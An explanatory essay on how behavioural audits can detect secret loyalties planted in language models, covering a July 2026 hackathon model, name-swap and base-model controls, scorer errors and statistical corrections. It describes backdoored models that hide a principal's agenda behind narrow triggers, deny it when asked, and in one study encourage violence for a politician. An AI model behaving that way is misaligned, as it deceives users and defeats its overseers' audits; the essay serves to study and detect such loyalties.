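# Unverified detections: what a behavioural audit can conclude about a hidden loyalty when no answer key exists

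## What is being audited, and what the auditor is not told

In AI safety research, a secret loyalty is a language model's tendency to advance one particular actor's interests, installed on purpose and not disclosed to the model's users, operators or auditors. Researchers call the favoured actor the principal. A principal can be a person, a company, a state or any other actor whose interests a model's answers could serve; the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions hostile states and executives at AI companies. The paper argues for treating secret loyalties separately because regulation, competition and public scrutiny may correct a bias that a developer documents openly, but are much less likely to correct one designed to escape notice.

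A model that promoted its principal's interests in every conversation would soon be found out, so a loyalty usually has an activation condition, meaning the circumstances in which it shows itself. Outside them the model behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, make this measurable by comparing the suspect model with its base model, the same model before the loyalty was trained into it. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the suspect model produces an output favouring the principal when condition *c* holds, and *p*₀(*c*) the same probability for the base model. A loyalty requires that *p*(*c*) is larger than *p*₀(*c*), and that the two models are about equally likely to favour the principal when *c* does not hold. They also require that someone installed the behaviour before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that the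 behaviour does harm when active.

The conditions that activate a hidden loyalty range from narrow to broad. The narrowest kind is the backdoor, which security researchers have studied for years. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes it as an attack in which the attacker chooses both a specific trigger and a specific bad behaviour in advance, and the model acts normally on most other inputs. In the broadest kind there is no fixed trigger, and the model decides whether to act for its principal based on its own reading of the situation. The models that Lamerton and Roger built fall between these, with a condition that depends on what kind of user is writing and what that user wants. Unless the condition is very broad, an auditor who does not know it can talk to a loyal model all day and see only the behaviour of an ordinary assistant.

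### Why auditors practise on planted behaviour

In a behavioural audit, also called a black-box audit, the auditor works only from the model's outputs, without access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), internal activations or training data. The auditor can ask the model whether it has a hidden agenda, write the first words of an answer and let the model continue, or stage a situation in which a model with a hidden loyalty could benefit its principal.

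Auditing methods need to be tested on models that really have a hidden loyalty, but there is no stock of confirmed real cases, so researchers make their own. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers train to have a specific unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. Whoever trained the model also has an answer key, a record of the behaviour they trained into it, and can mark an auditor's conclusion right or wrong. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, to compare auditing techniques on the same models. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind game run by the AI developer Anthropic, in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective.

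The drawback is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than a real one, or may leave traces that come from the planting and have nothing to do with loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training techniques and made some behaviours subtle and others overt. This helps, but nobody can check how well their collection matches real secret loyalties without having some real ones to compare it with.

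How hard the exercise is depends heavily on what the auditor gets to know beforehand. An affordance level is a statement of how much the auditor is told or allowed to use. Lamerton and Roger grade the knowledge in five steps:

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | Activation condition, principal and behaviour |
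| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | Principal and behaviour |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | Activation condition and behaviour |
| 5 | Principal and activation condition | Confirmation that the loyalty exists |

Levels 3 and 4 reveal different halves of the secret. In Lamerton and Roger's own audits with fixed prompts, detection stayed at zero up to level 3 and rose modestly once the auditor knew the principal.

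All five levels describe what the auditor knows before the audit, not whether the auditor learns the correct answer afterwards. Research papers rarely have to raise that second question, because the people who run the experiment hold the answer key and publish it with the results. If the auditor never receives an answer key, a claim to have found a loyalty, or to have identified its principal, is an unverified detection, which means that it may be correct but nobody has checked it.

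### The challenge of July 2026

A public case of this kind came out of the Secret Loyalties Hackathon, a research sprint held from 24 to 26 July 2026. Apart Research, which runs such sprints, organised it with Formation Research, where Lamerton works. Ω Labs' *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), the announcement for the Montréal site, lists a briefing on Friday evening, building on Saturday, submissions by the end of Sunday, and no requirement for earlier experience with secret loyalties. Participants could build model organisms, test defences or work on governance. The detection and auditing track was about whether auditors can tell a secretly loyal model from a clean one.

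The organisers supplied models for that purpose. One of them, sl-organism-a-7b, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download. In *sl-organism-a-7b*, the short page that comes with the model, Alamerton warns that it "may contain a covert, deceptively-triggered behaviour", and asks participants to determine whether it has a secret loyalty and, if it does, to describe what activates the loyalty and how the model then behaves. Any such loyalty responds only to a narrow, private trigger and is otherwise dormant. Alamerton deliberately withholds everything else, since working it out is the exercise.

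The words "may contain" allow the auditor to answer "nothing". In most published experiments on model organisms, the auditor knows that something is there and has to find out what. Alamerton's *sl-organism-c-7b* describes a sibling model from the same challenge in the same words, so we can't tell from the wording whether both models, one or neither has a hidden loyalty. The page's phrase "research model organism" may imply that the model contains something, but an organiser who wanted to measure false alarms would include a clean model and describe it exactly like the rest.

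On Lamerton and Roger's scale, the participants were at level 2. They knew that secret loyalties exist, but did not know the principal or the condition. They could also download the weights, so they were not confined to a behavioural audit. Alamerton names the base model, so any participant could put the same question to the model before and after the suspicious training and compare the answers. An outsider who audits a commercial product can seldom make that comparison.

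The participants had not received the answer by the end of July. Alamerton's page for the first model had no answer key on 27 July, as the sprint closed, and the page for its sibling model had none on 31 July. No key seems to have appeared elsewhere either.

### One participant's audit

One participant, a newcomer to AI safety, spent the weekend testing sl-organism-a-7b and published a short account of the results. The audit's design borrows from how security teams think about insider threats. A company that suspects an employee of working for someone else learns more by giving the employee problems to solve and watching the solutions than by asking directly. The participant wrote a Python program that applied this idea to the model in three stages, each with its own kind of prompt.

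The program began with direct questions about hidden loyalties, hidden instructions and underlying motives. The model answered every time that it had none, and the rest of its output was boilerplate about security, bias and safety. The participant had expected this and scored it as "100% evasion".

The next tests were stress scenarios, which put the model in high-stakes corporate and policy situations where serving some hypothetical principal would mean giving up objective judgement, such as assessing a security vulnerability or a set of financial figures. The model tended to downplay vulnerabilities in fictional software, and it advised against disclosing them publicly.

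In the last stage, the participant gave the model business and legal scenarios that differed only in whether the company named was the "target" or the "control". For the control, the model recommended strict economic metrics and regulatory scrutiny. For the target, it explained away market concentration, softened its objections on compliance and suggested public-relations strategies. The participant reads this as a clear bias towards the target.

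Holding a weekend project to the standard of a journal article would be unfair, and the participant does not ask for that. At the end of the account, the participant plans to extend the tests to larger models and says that further research has to establish whether the method is reliable. One strength of the design is its use of a matched control, a comparison case that differs from the tested one only in the feature under suspicion. The participant changes a name and leaves everything else alone, which is much better than reading a model's answers about one company and deciding that they sound friendly.

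Still, the three results differ greatly in strength as evidence. The denials are almost no evidence of a hidden loyalty. "Evasion" presupposes that there was something to evade, and a clean model asked whether it has a secret agenda would also truthfully say no. The vulnerability result is hard to interpret because the software was fictional and no identifiable principal stood to gain from the model's advice. Keeping a flaw out of public view for a time is also common practice in computer security, where researchers often tell the vendor first and publish after the repair. A small model can also downplay a vulnerability because it misjudges the risk, without any hidden loyalty.

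The remaining finding, the double standard between the two companies, is the interesting one, but the published account gives little detail about it. The participant does not name the companies, explain how one of them came to be the target, give the number of prompts or samples, or state a rule for scoring an answer as soft or strict. The participant also does not report running the same prompts on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of these omissions leaves room for a mundane explanation. A few samples can differ by chance, and any model can answer differently about a famous company and an invented one. If the base model treats the target just as gently, the double standard did not come from the training of sl-organism-a-7b.

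The finding also does not fit well with the task description. Alamerton describes a behaviour that stays dormant except under a narrow, private trigger. The participant does not report searching for a trigger, and found softness towards the target in ordinary business and legal scenarios. The scenarios may have contained the trigger by accident, or the behaviour may appear more widely than its makers intended. But if the description is accurate, a bias that appears this readily is more likely to be something other than the planted loyalty, such as a habit of the base model. The participant does not, however, claim to have found the trigger or that the target is the principal.

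A second audit of the same model would help, but none seems to have been published. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, showed 3,363 downloads in the month up to 27 July. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people tried the model, but some of those who did may have found nothing and seen no reason to write that up.

In most other public work from the sprint, by contrast, the researcher had the answer key. *LoyalLens*, by 2vane, trained a loyal model and a control model on data that differed in only about 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with fictional principals, and then looked for a difference in their internals. The method separated the two models perfectly, but 2vane knew their full history, and a behavioural auditor could not have obtained this result without access to the internals. *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, by xero91, released ten small add-ons for a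 Qwen model, each of which installs a loyalty. An answer key exists for these, but xero91 tells the public only what category each principal belongs to.

### Three claims that one finding can suggest

Suppose the double standard is real, and call the target company X. A reader could conclude from the audit that sl-organism-a-7b differs from its base model, that it favours X, or that somebody installed X as its principal. These claims need different evidence, and it is very easy to start by arguing for one and end up concluding another.

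The weakest claim is that the model differs from its base model. Here that is true almost by definition, since Alamerton states that the model has had further training, and training changes outputs. A narrower and more useful claim is that the two models differ in how they treat X, which the auditor can show by sending the same prompts to both. Lamerton and Roger's experience suggests that nobody should skip this step, because when they gave their auditing program full knowledge of the principal and the condition, a small model with no loyalty training produced loyal-looking outputs in 70% of its audits.

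To test whether the model favours X, the auditor holds the model fixed, changes the company name, and looks for a difference too large and too regular to be chance. The participant made this comparison. It cannot replace a comparison with the base model, or be replaced by one. In a hypothetical example, the model recommends lenient treatment for X in 8 of 10 scenarios and for the control company in 3. If the base model also gives 8 and 3, the favouritism is real, but the later training did not produce it. If the base model gives 3 and 3, the extra five came with the training. The model can therefore favour X without treating X differently from its base model. Taken at face value, the published account of the audit supports the claim that the model favours X, but does not establish whether it treats X differently from its base model.

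The strongest of the three claims is that somebody installed X as the model's principal. If it is true, the model must favour X more than its base model does, at least when the activation condition holds. But favouring X in this way does not show that somebody installed the loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes the content of a motivation, such as loyalty to a particular actor, from its origin, such as insertion by an attacker or an accident of training. A behavioural audit observes what the model does now, so it can assess content fairly directly. Origin depends on what people did and intended months earlier, so an auditor who has only outputs must infer it by asking how probable the pattern would be if nobody had planned it. For instance, further training on ordinary business writing could leave a model more favourable to large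 companies without anyone having wanted that.

How much this matters depends partly on the definition of a secret loyalty, and published definitions differ slightly. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed the loyalty. Read literally, that would cover an accidental bias towards X that nobody had noticed. The definition in Ω Labs' announcement requires that someone intentionally caused the model to serve its principal, and Lamerton and Roger likewise require that the loyalty was installed. The stricter definition is better because "principal" implies someone on whose behalf the model acts, and because an accidental bias calls for a different response from sabotage. But an auditor who works from behaviour alone cannot observe whether someone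 installed the loyalty intentionally, which the stricter definition requires.

### Deployed models come without a key

A record of what was trained into sl-organism-a-7b presumably exists, and its makers know the answer and could publish it. A hospital or ministry that wonders whether a commercial model's advice favours somebody has no organiser to ask. If the model has a hidden loyalty, the people who know about it are those who installed it, and they have every reason to keep quiet. If it has none, there is no document certifying that. Searching the developer's own training records is valuable but may not settle the question, because the principal may be an executive of that developer, or an outsider may have slipped material into the training data without the developer noticing.

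The hospital is worse off than the participants were in most respects. The participants could compare against the base model, and they knew from a page they were given what sort of thing to look for and that its trigger would be narrow. They also had good reason to think that something was there, since it would be strange to set a challenge in which every model was clean. An auditor of a deployed model has none of this, and a far lower chance that there is anything to find.

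The one well-known episode with a deployed model came to light in July 2025, when Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a case matching this description as a reason to take the threat seriously. The model's behaviour showed that it gave one man special treatment, and his identity was clear. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how the behaviour arose, which only xAI is in a position to know.

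## Comparing how a model treats different names

The participant's test with two companies is the basic measurement in a behavioural audit for favouritism. The auditor writes scenarios in which a lenient answer would help company A, such as a regulator assessing its merger, then copies each one with company B's name instead. The model answers each version several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A person or a second language model then scores each answer as lenient or strict, using a rule the auditor wrote beforehand. The model's rate for each name is the share of its answers scored as lenient. If the rate is 70% for A and 40% for B, the model favours A by 30 percentage points.

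Scoring is easier when the scenario has a right answer. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, language models reviewed short pieces of Python code, some of which had bugs, and only the tag naming the AI system that had supposedly written the code changed. Auditors can compare how many bugs a reviewer misses under each tag without having to argue about what counts as lenient. Advice on a merger has no right answer to check against, so the scoring rule matters much more.

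### What else changes with the name

The comparison depends on changing only the name, which is difficult because the model knows things about real companies. If company A holds most of its market and company B is a small competitor, a model that recommends more scrutiny for A may be right. The scenarios in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, the participant's account, concerned market concentration and compliance. A company's size and record ought to affect advice on both subjects. The control company should therefore resemble the target in size, sector and fame, and the facts in the scenario should be plausible for both companies.

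Swapping names can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to loyalty, even when the swap preserves all the relevant facts. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on seeing through false politeness, includes a test that renames the characters in 170 scenes but keeps their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Two language models checked that the meaning hadn't changed, and the researchers dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or that they couldn't resolve. With the new names, the average accuracy of four of the five models tested still fell by 3.5 to 9.7 points.

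Some of the change is also unrelated to names. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical case descriptions and counted how often the model's diagnosis changed. Merely paraphrasing the description changed the diagnosis almost as often. An auditor who saw only the gender-swap result would report gender bias, when much of the change could be ordinary instability.

An auditor needs to know how much the answers change when nothing important has changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, uses two checks that also suit a loyalty audit. One replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". The other runs the same 500 cases through a model twice, with the randomness setting at zero, and counts how many answers differ. In a loyalty audit, the equivalent of the first check is to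 swap B for a third ordinary company. If that swap moves the rate by 15 points, a 15-point gap between A and B is little evidence of loyalty.

Small differences in wording can distort the comparison even more. In *c0_matched*, bookxd (2026) describes a clean model from the same hackathon that recommends monitoring software from six invented vendors and has no loyalty to any of them. Adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share of the recommendations by up to 41.5 percentage points. If the scenario for A mentions reliability and the scenario for B doesn't, the auditor may be measuring the effect of the word "reliability". To avoid this, bookxd derives every version from one set of prompts by editing one detail.

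### What each control rules out

Comparing A with another name, B, rules out general leniency. A model that softens its advice for every company will soften it for A too, and an auditor can see that A gets nothing extra only by comparing its rate with B's. Comparing A with an anonymous version of the scenario is not enough. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on motions, first with no party mentioned and then with the motion attributed to a party. Some models became more supportive when a party was named, but in some cases the effect was broad and favoured no particular party. An auditor who tried only one party could have mistaken this effect for a preference for that party.

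Comparing a model with its base model shows whether a preference predates the suspicious training. Ordinary models have many preferences. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models treat politicians, countries and companies, and found that the models were less accurate on names they were biased towards or against. Auditors who know that something is hidden are especially likely to mistake a quirk of the base model for a planted behaviour. In a public contest by the trading firm Jane Street, entrants looked for triggers in three modified versions of the language model DeepSeek-V3. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, written by one entrant, describes how claims to be ChatGPT and unprompted German set off long investigations, although the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 shows some of the same oddities.

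Removing the suspected activation condition tests for an unconditional bias. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model helps a politician only when the user holds extreme views. The auditor keeps the politician and makes the user moderate. If the favouritism stays the same, the suspected condition isn't what produces it, and the model may favour the politician whatever the user's views. To use this control, the auditor has to guess the condition, and at affordance level 2 has to do so unaided.

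An auditor can also remove a condition in more than one way. If the condition is that the user works in a regulated industry, the prompt can leave the industry out or name an unregulated one. bookxd found that, in four test configurations, comparing prompts that met the condition with neutral prompts revealed one of the four conditional loyalties, and adding prompts that contradicted the condition revealed all four. An auditor should run both comparisons, since the extra work is small.

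### Subtracting the base model's preference

The name swap and the base-model comparison combine into one number, which statisticians call a difference-in-differences. Let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the audited model's rates for the two names, and *r*₀(A) and *r*₀(B) the base model's rates on the same prompts. Then

*D* = [*r*(A) − *r*(B)] − [*r*₀(A) − *r*₀(B)].

The first bracket measures how much the audited model favours A over B, and the second measures how much the base model already did. *D* is the change in that preference during later training.

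Suppose the audited model is lenient towards A in 70% of its answers and towards B in 40%, and the base model's rates are 60% and 40%. The audited model favours A by 30 points, but the base model already favours A by 20, so *D* is only 10 points.

Those 10 points could easily be due to chance. The standard error measures how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. With *n* independent answers per rate, its square is the sum of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* over the four rates. With 50 answers per rate, the sum is (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24)/50 = 0.0186, and its square root is about 0.14, or 14 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −17 to +37 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one. For 10 points to be twice the standard error, the audit would need about 370 answers per rate, or nearly 1,500 in total.

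That calculation treats every answer as independent. Fifty answers to five scenarios provide less evidence than fifty answers to fifty scenarios, because a peculiarity of one scenario affects all ten of its answers. But the auditor can make use of both names appearing in the same scenarios. bookxd uses McNemar's test, which excludes every prompt where the edit made no difference and checks whether the remaining changes favour one name. If 10 prompts change and 9 of them change in A's favour, ten flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. For the full comparison, the auditor can calculate *D* separately for each scenario and see how much it varies.

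*D* can also mislead when the base model treats the two names very differently. Suppose the base model is lenient towards A in 50% of cases and towards B in 10%, and further training doubles the odds of leniency for every company. The rates rise to 67% and 18%, so *D* is 8.5 points even though the training did not favour A. The easiest way to avoid this is to choose a B whose rate in the base model is close to A's.

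The harder problem is that training without any loyalty in it also shifts preferences. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which tries to predict unintended behaviour from training data, notes that further training inevitably changes how a model treats particular entities. Neutral data causes much smaller changes than biased data, so the researchers ignore changes below a threshold. Some side effects appear only under certain conditions. *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which well-meant training caused such misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of the July challenge. A positive *D* therefore shows that something in the later training favoured A, but does not establish a loyalty.

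A better reference than the base model would be a clean model with similar further training and no loyalty. 2vane and bookxd each trained one for this purpose. bookxd recommends it over the base model because the base model has no information about the six invented vendors, so it can't show how their advertised properties affect the answers. Even a clean model is a noisy reference. bookxd trained three from different random starting points, and one showed a statistically significant conditional effect, although the true effect was zero by design. Auditors usually don't have even one clean model, and they almost never have three to compare.

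The participant's audit measures only the first bracket. Since the participant has released the code, anyone can measure the second by running the same scenarios through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The sibling model from the challenge could serve as another reference, though it might have a loyalty of its own. If *D* were close to zero with a few hundred answers per rate, the double standard would already be present in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A large *D* would make the finding much more interesting, but the participant would still have to find out what activates the behaviour.

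### What happened when researchers ran the controls

In a May 2026 paper, Lamerton and Roger used all three kinds of control on models in which they had installed a loyalty themselves. They trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a specific politician. The loyalty activates when there is evidence that the user holds extreme views which would help this politician if the user acted on them. The models then encourage the user to act, even if that means violence or sabotage.

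They first confirmed that the loyalty was present, using conversations that were not in the training data and came from a different language model. With the right politician and the right kind of user, the three models showed the loyal behaviour in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 conversations. With the right politician but not the right kind of user, they showed it in at most 5 of 200. When the extreme user supported one of eight other politicians, they showed it in at most 1 of 100, which gives a principal selectivity of 99 to 100%. These differences are clear without a statistical test, but the tests relied on knowing both the politician and the kind of user that triggers the loyalty.

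The audits started with less. Five of the techniques used fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the beginning of its answer for it;
- writing the beginning of a supposedly private planning note;
- having the model continue a text without the usual chat format;
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

Each technique produced 30 answers per model and affordance level, so each model gave 150 answers at each level. A detection meant that the model either admitted the loyalty or displayed it. After checking by hand, Lamerton and Roger counted these detections:

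| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Each untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 (no principal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 4 (principal) | 7 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Level 5 (principal and condition) | 7 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

Even at level 4, detections made up only 3% to 6% of the answers. The best single result at that level was 5 detections in 30 answers, from plain questioning of the 7B model.

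Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing program in which one language model plays the user and holds whole conversations with the model under test. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, Petri's scores for the trained models stayed close to those for the untrained ones, and a manual reading of the transcripts confirmed that the loyal behaviour had not appeared. At level 5, the ceiling, they instructed Petri to play an angry supporter of the politician, ready to do something drastic. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of transcripts for the smallest trained model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest.

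The smallest untrained model, however, showed it in 70%. An auditor who looked only at the trained 1.5B model would see 8 loyal-looking transcripts in 20 and probably report a detection. If the auditor also tested its base model, they would find 14 in 20 and conclude that the training had made the model safer. With 20 transcripts each, the 30-point difference is only about twice its 15-point standard error, so it could be partly luck. Still, the comparison shows that a 40% rate on its own is not evidence of a hidden loyalty here. The most likely explanation is that a very small model is bad at refusing harmful requests and will encourage almost any angry user, whichever politician the user supports.

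The auditor needs both controls here. The earlier test showed that the trained 1.5B model did have the loyalty, so comparing it only with the base model gives the wrong answer. The auditor also needs to know how often both models encourage an equally angry supporter of someone else. If the base model encouraged supporters of every politician 70% of the time, and the trained model encouraged its principal's supporters 40% of the time and other politicians' supporters never, *D* would be 40 points. These figures are hypothetical because Lamerton and Roger did not publish a name swap for the 1.5B models.

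They published a comparison across names for the trained 7B model at the ceiling level. With the fixed prompts and 50 answers per name, the detection rate was 18% for the true principal and between 4% and 8% for each of four other politicians. The confidence interval for the true principal runs from 10% to 31%, overlapping the others, whose upper ends lie between 13.5% and 19%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the gap between the true principal and the 8% politician is only about one and a half standard errors. Pooling the four alternatives raises it to about two. The true principal also stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

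The untrained 7B model produced no verified detections in its 150 answers about the true principal at this level. Its rate for the other politicians can't be below zero, so *r*₀(A) − *r*₀(B) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot make *D* smaller than the 10 to 14 points between the names. This assumes that both sets of numbers were checked in the same way. This baseline makes the evidence for the 7B model better than a name swap alone would, but the auditor had to know the principal and the condition to obtain it. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri swap at level 4, without the condition, the true principal no longer stood out.

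### Errors in the scoring

Reading thousands of transcripts is tedious, so auditors usually have another language model score them. For the conversations that confirmed the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared its verdicts with their own on 50 transcripts. The verdicts matched on 45 (90%). In the other five, the scorer reported a loyalty that the researchers did not see. The researchers agreed with 25 of the 30 verdicts of loyalty, including 7 of the 10 for transcripts about the wrong politician.

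Errors of this kind distort a comparison less than they distort a single rate, if they affect both names equally. If the scorer wrongly marks a tenth of the strict answers as lenient for both companies, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 27. If it makes this mistake only for company A, and both companies have a true lenient rate of 40%, they will appear 6 points apart. Comparing the results with the base model's answers, scored the same way, removes much of that false gap. The auditor can also replace the company names with a neutral label before scoring, which prevents any bias the scorer has about the names from affecting the result.

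In the audits with fixed prompts, the scorer did worse. Lamerton and Roger report that it was right in 71 of the 106 cases it flagged, or 67%. These numbers don't match their detailed results, where the verified detections add up to 103, so the 67% may describe only part of the audits. They reviewed each flagged answer by hand and removed the false ones before publishing the detection rates.

An auditor without an answer key cannot repeat that review. Lamerton and Roger compared each flagged answer with the loyalty they had installed. If a model claimed to be loyal to another politician, or to the right one under a different condition, they counted it as a false positive. The scorer also knew the installed loyalty, even at levels 1 and 2, where the auditor asking the questions was supposed to know almost nothing. So the zeros in the table mean only that no answer matched the known loyalty,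 and the models may still have given other suspicious answers. The clean record of the untrained models depends on the same filter.

An outside auditor can still reread the answers and check whether the scorer understood them. Anyone can verify, for example, that a model recommended that a regulator ignore a merger. But when a model names a politician it supposedly serves, the auditor has no answer key to check the name against. Published detection rates from this kind of experiment therefore overstate how well an audit without a key would do, because they leave out the false leads the auditor would have to follow.

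### When no base model is available

A hospital auditing a commercial model usually can't access its base model, but it can compare X, the company it suspects the model of favouring, with many other names. If it uses only one control company, any gap could be due to something odd about that company. The auditor can use twenty similar companies instead to see how much the rate normally varies between names and where X falls in that range. This only requires the ability to send prompts, and it distinguishes an unusual preference from normal variation, though it doesn't reveal where the preference came from.

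If the suspected principal is the model's own developer, the auditor can vary the identity the model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models either their true identity or a false one and measured how often they answered in favour of the company or product associated with them. If the preference changes with the stated identity, it comes at least partly from a general tendency to favour whichever company or product the model is told it belongs to. That tendency is less likely to explain the preference if the model still favours the same company under a false identity.

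An auditor can also use related models instead of the base model, such as an older version of the same product, if the developer still offers it, or several models built on the same base. The contestant in the Jane Street challenge compared the three modified models with each other and sent prompts to the public DeepSeek-V3 through an online service. However, related models may share the loyalty, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

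Models from other companies are less likely to share a model's hidden loyalty. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gave models from several developers news stories about those developers' controversies, and estimated how much more gently each model treats stories about its own maker than stories about the others. The other companies' models serve as a baseline, roughly as a base model would. If every model treats a particular scandal as minor, it may well be minor. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reshuffled the data 100,000 times and counted how often a gap as large as the real one appeared.

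Of the 13 models in the detailed results, 12 favoured their own maker by more than chance would explain. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest estimate, at 0.183 on the study's scale, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest, at 0.017, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So it is fairly normal for a commercial model to favour its developer. An auditor who finds this bias should check whether it is larger than in comparable models, because the bias alone is weak evidence that anyone planted it.

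## Chance findings and empty results

An auditor at affordance level 2 has no particular name to suspect, so they must compare how the model treats each name on a list of candidates, and the length of that list affects what a result means. Suppose the auditor tests 40 politicians, companies and governments, and counts a name as a hit if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap in treatment at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the model favours nobody and the tests are independent, the chance of no hits is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The auditor therefore has about an 87% chance of finding at least one false "principal" in a clean model, and will find two on average.

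In practice the tests are rarely independent. If the auditor compares all 40 names with the same control company, and the model's answers about the control happen to be strict, many names will look favoured at once. There are still two false hits on average, but they come in clumps, and a clump of related names can look like a coherent finding. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which uncorrected tests inflated the rate of false findings.

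### Correcting for the length of the list

The usual fix is to require stronger evidence for each name. In Holm's method, the auditor sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next at most 0.05/39, and so on. The auditor stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of one or more false hits at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

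Benjamini and Hochberg's method is more lenient. The auditor finds the largest rank *r* at which the *r*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *r*/40, and accepts every name up to that rank. Averaged over many audits, false hits make up at most 5% of the reported hits, as long as any dependence between the tests is fairly benign. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0010, 0.0020 and 0.0036, and the other 37 are all above 0.05. Under Holm's method, the auditor accepts only the first name, because 0.0020 is more than 0.05/39. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's, the auditor accepts all three, because the limit at rank 3 is 0.00375.

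Holm's method is the better choice for a published accusation, since wrongly naming a politician as a model's principal does real damage. The lenient method is fine for deciding which names deserve a closer look. Both methods require a manageable number of extra answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, Holm's strictest threshold for 40 names requires about 2.1 times as many answers per name as an uncorrected test.

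The auditor can also shuffle the names. If all 40 names went through the same scenarios, the auditor can randomly reassign the scores among the names within each scenario, recalculate every name's rate, and record how far the highest one stands out. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how far the top name stands out when names don't matter. The real top name counts as a hit only if it stands out more than the top name in 95% of the shuffles. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) use a version of this test in *Measurement Under Selection* to check where a language model's errors concentrate. Because the test uses the highest result from each shuffle, it accounts for both the length of the list and any dependence between the tests.

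Shuffling assumes that the names would be interchangeable in a model without a loyalty, but real companies are not interchangeable. An auditor with access to the base model can reduce this problem by shuffling each name's change from the base model instead of its raw rate. If an auditor without a base model compares company X with 20 similar ones and X comes top, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%, but only if the auditor chose X before the comparison, because one company always comes top.

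### Why the best hit looks too good

Searching also exaggerates the size of any effect it finds. Suppose a model is lenient towards each of 40 names 40% of the time, and the auditor collects 50 answers per name. By chance alone, the most favoured name will typically score about 55% and the least favoured about 25%. An auditor who compares those two names will find a gap of about 30 points, even though the model favours neither.

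Repantis and colleagues had this problem with real data when they tested 34 properties of exam-style questions to see which went with more or fewer errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. In the data used for the search, the error rate was 36 points lower for questions with a high density of phrases naming entities. The p-value was 0.008, but correcting for the 34 candidates raised it to 0.28. On questions set aside beforehand, the difference shrank to 5 points. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the true difference is zero. Real effects shrink too, and in another experiment, where they had deliberately made some questions harder, the average difference fell from 46 points to 34.

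### Choices made after seeing the answers

An auditor who tests only one name can have the same problem without noticing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who run a single sensible test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. One example is a study reporting that women wear red or pink more often at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colours, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would have suited their theory just as well. They also compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while another team, in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. When such choices depend on the data, the published p-value can be too small even if the researchers ran only one analysis and did not cheat.

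A loyalty audit probably has more of these forks than a psychology experiment, because the auditor both writes the scenarios and decides what counts as leniency. If a model recommends a full investigation of company X but adds some advice on public relations, the auditor could reasonably count the advice as leniency. If the model had left out the advice and recommended a shorter investigation, the auditor could reasonably have counted that instead. If it had been unusually harsh on X, the auditor could have begun to suspect a loyalty to X's main rival. All three responses lead to a finding, even though the auditor makes only one comparison in each case.

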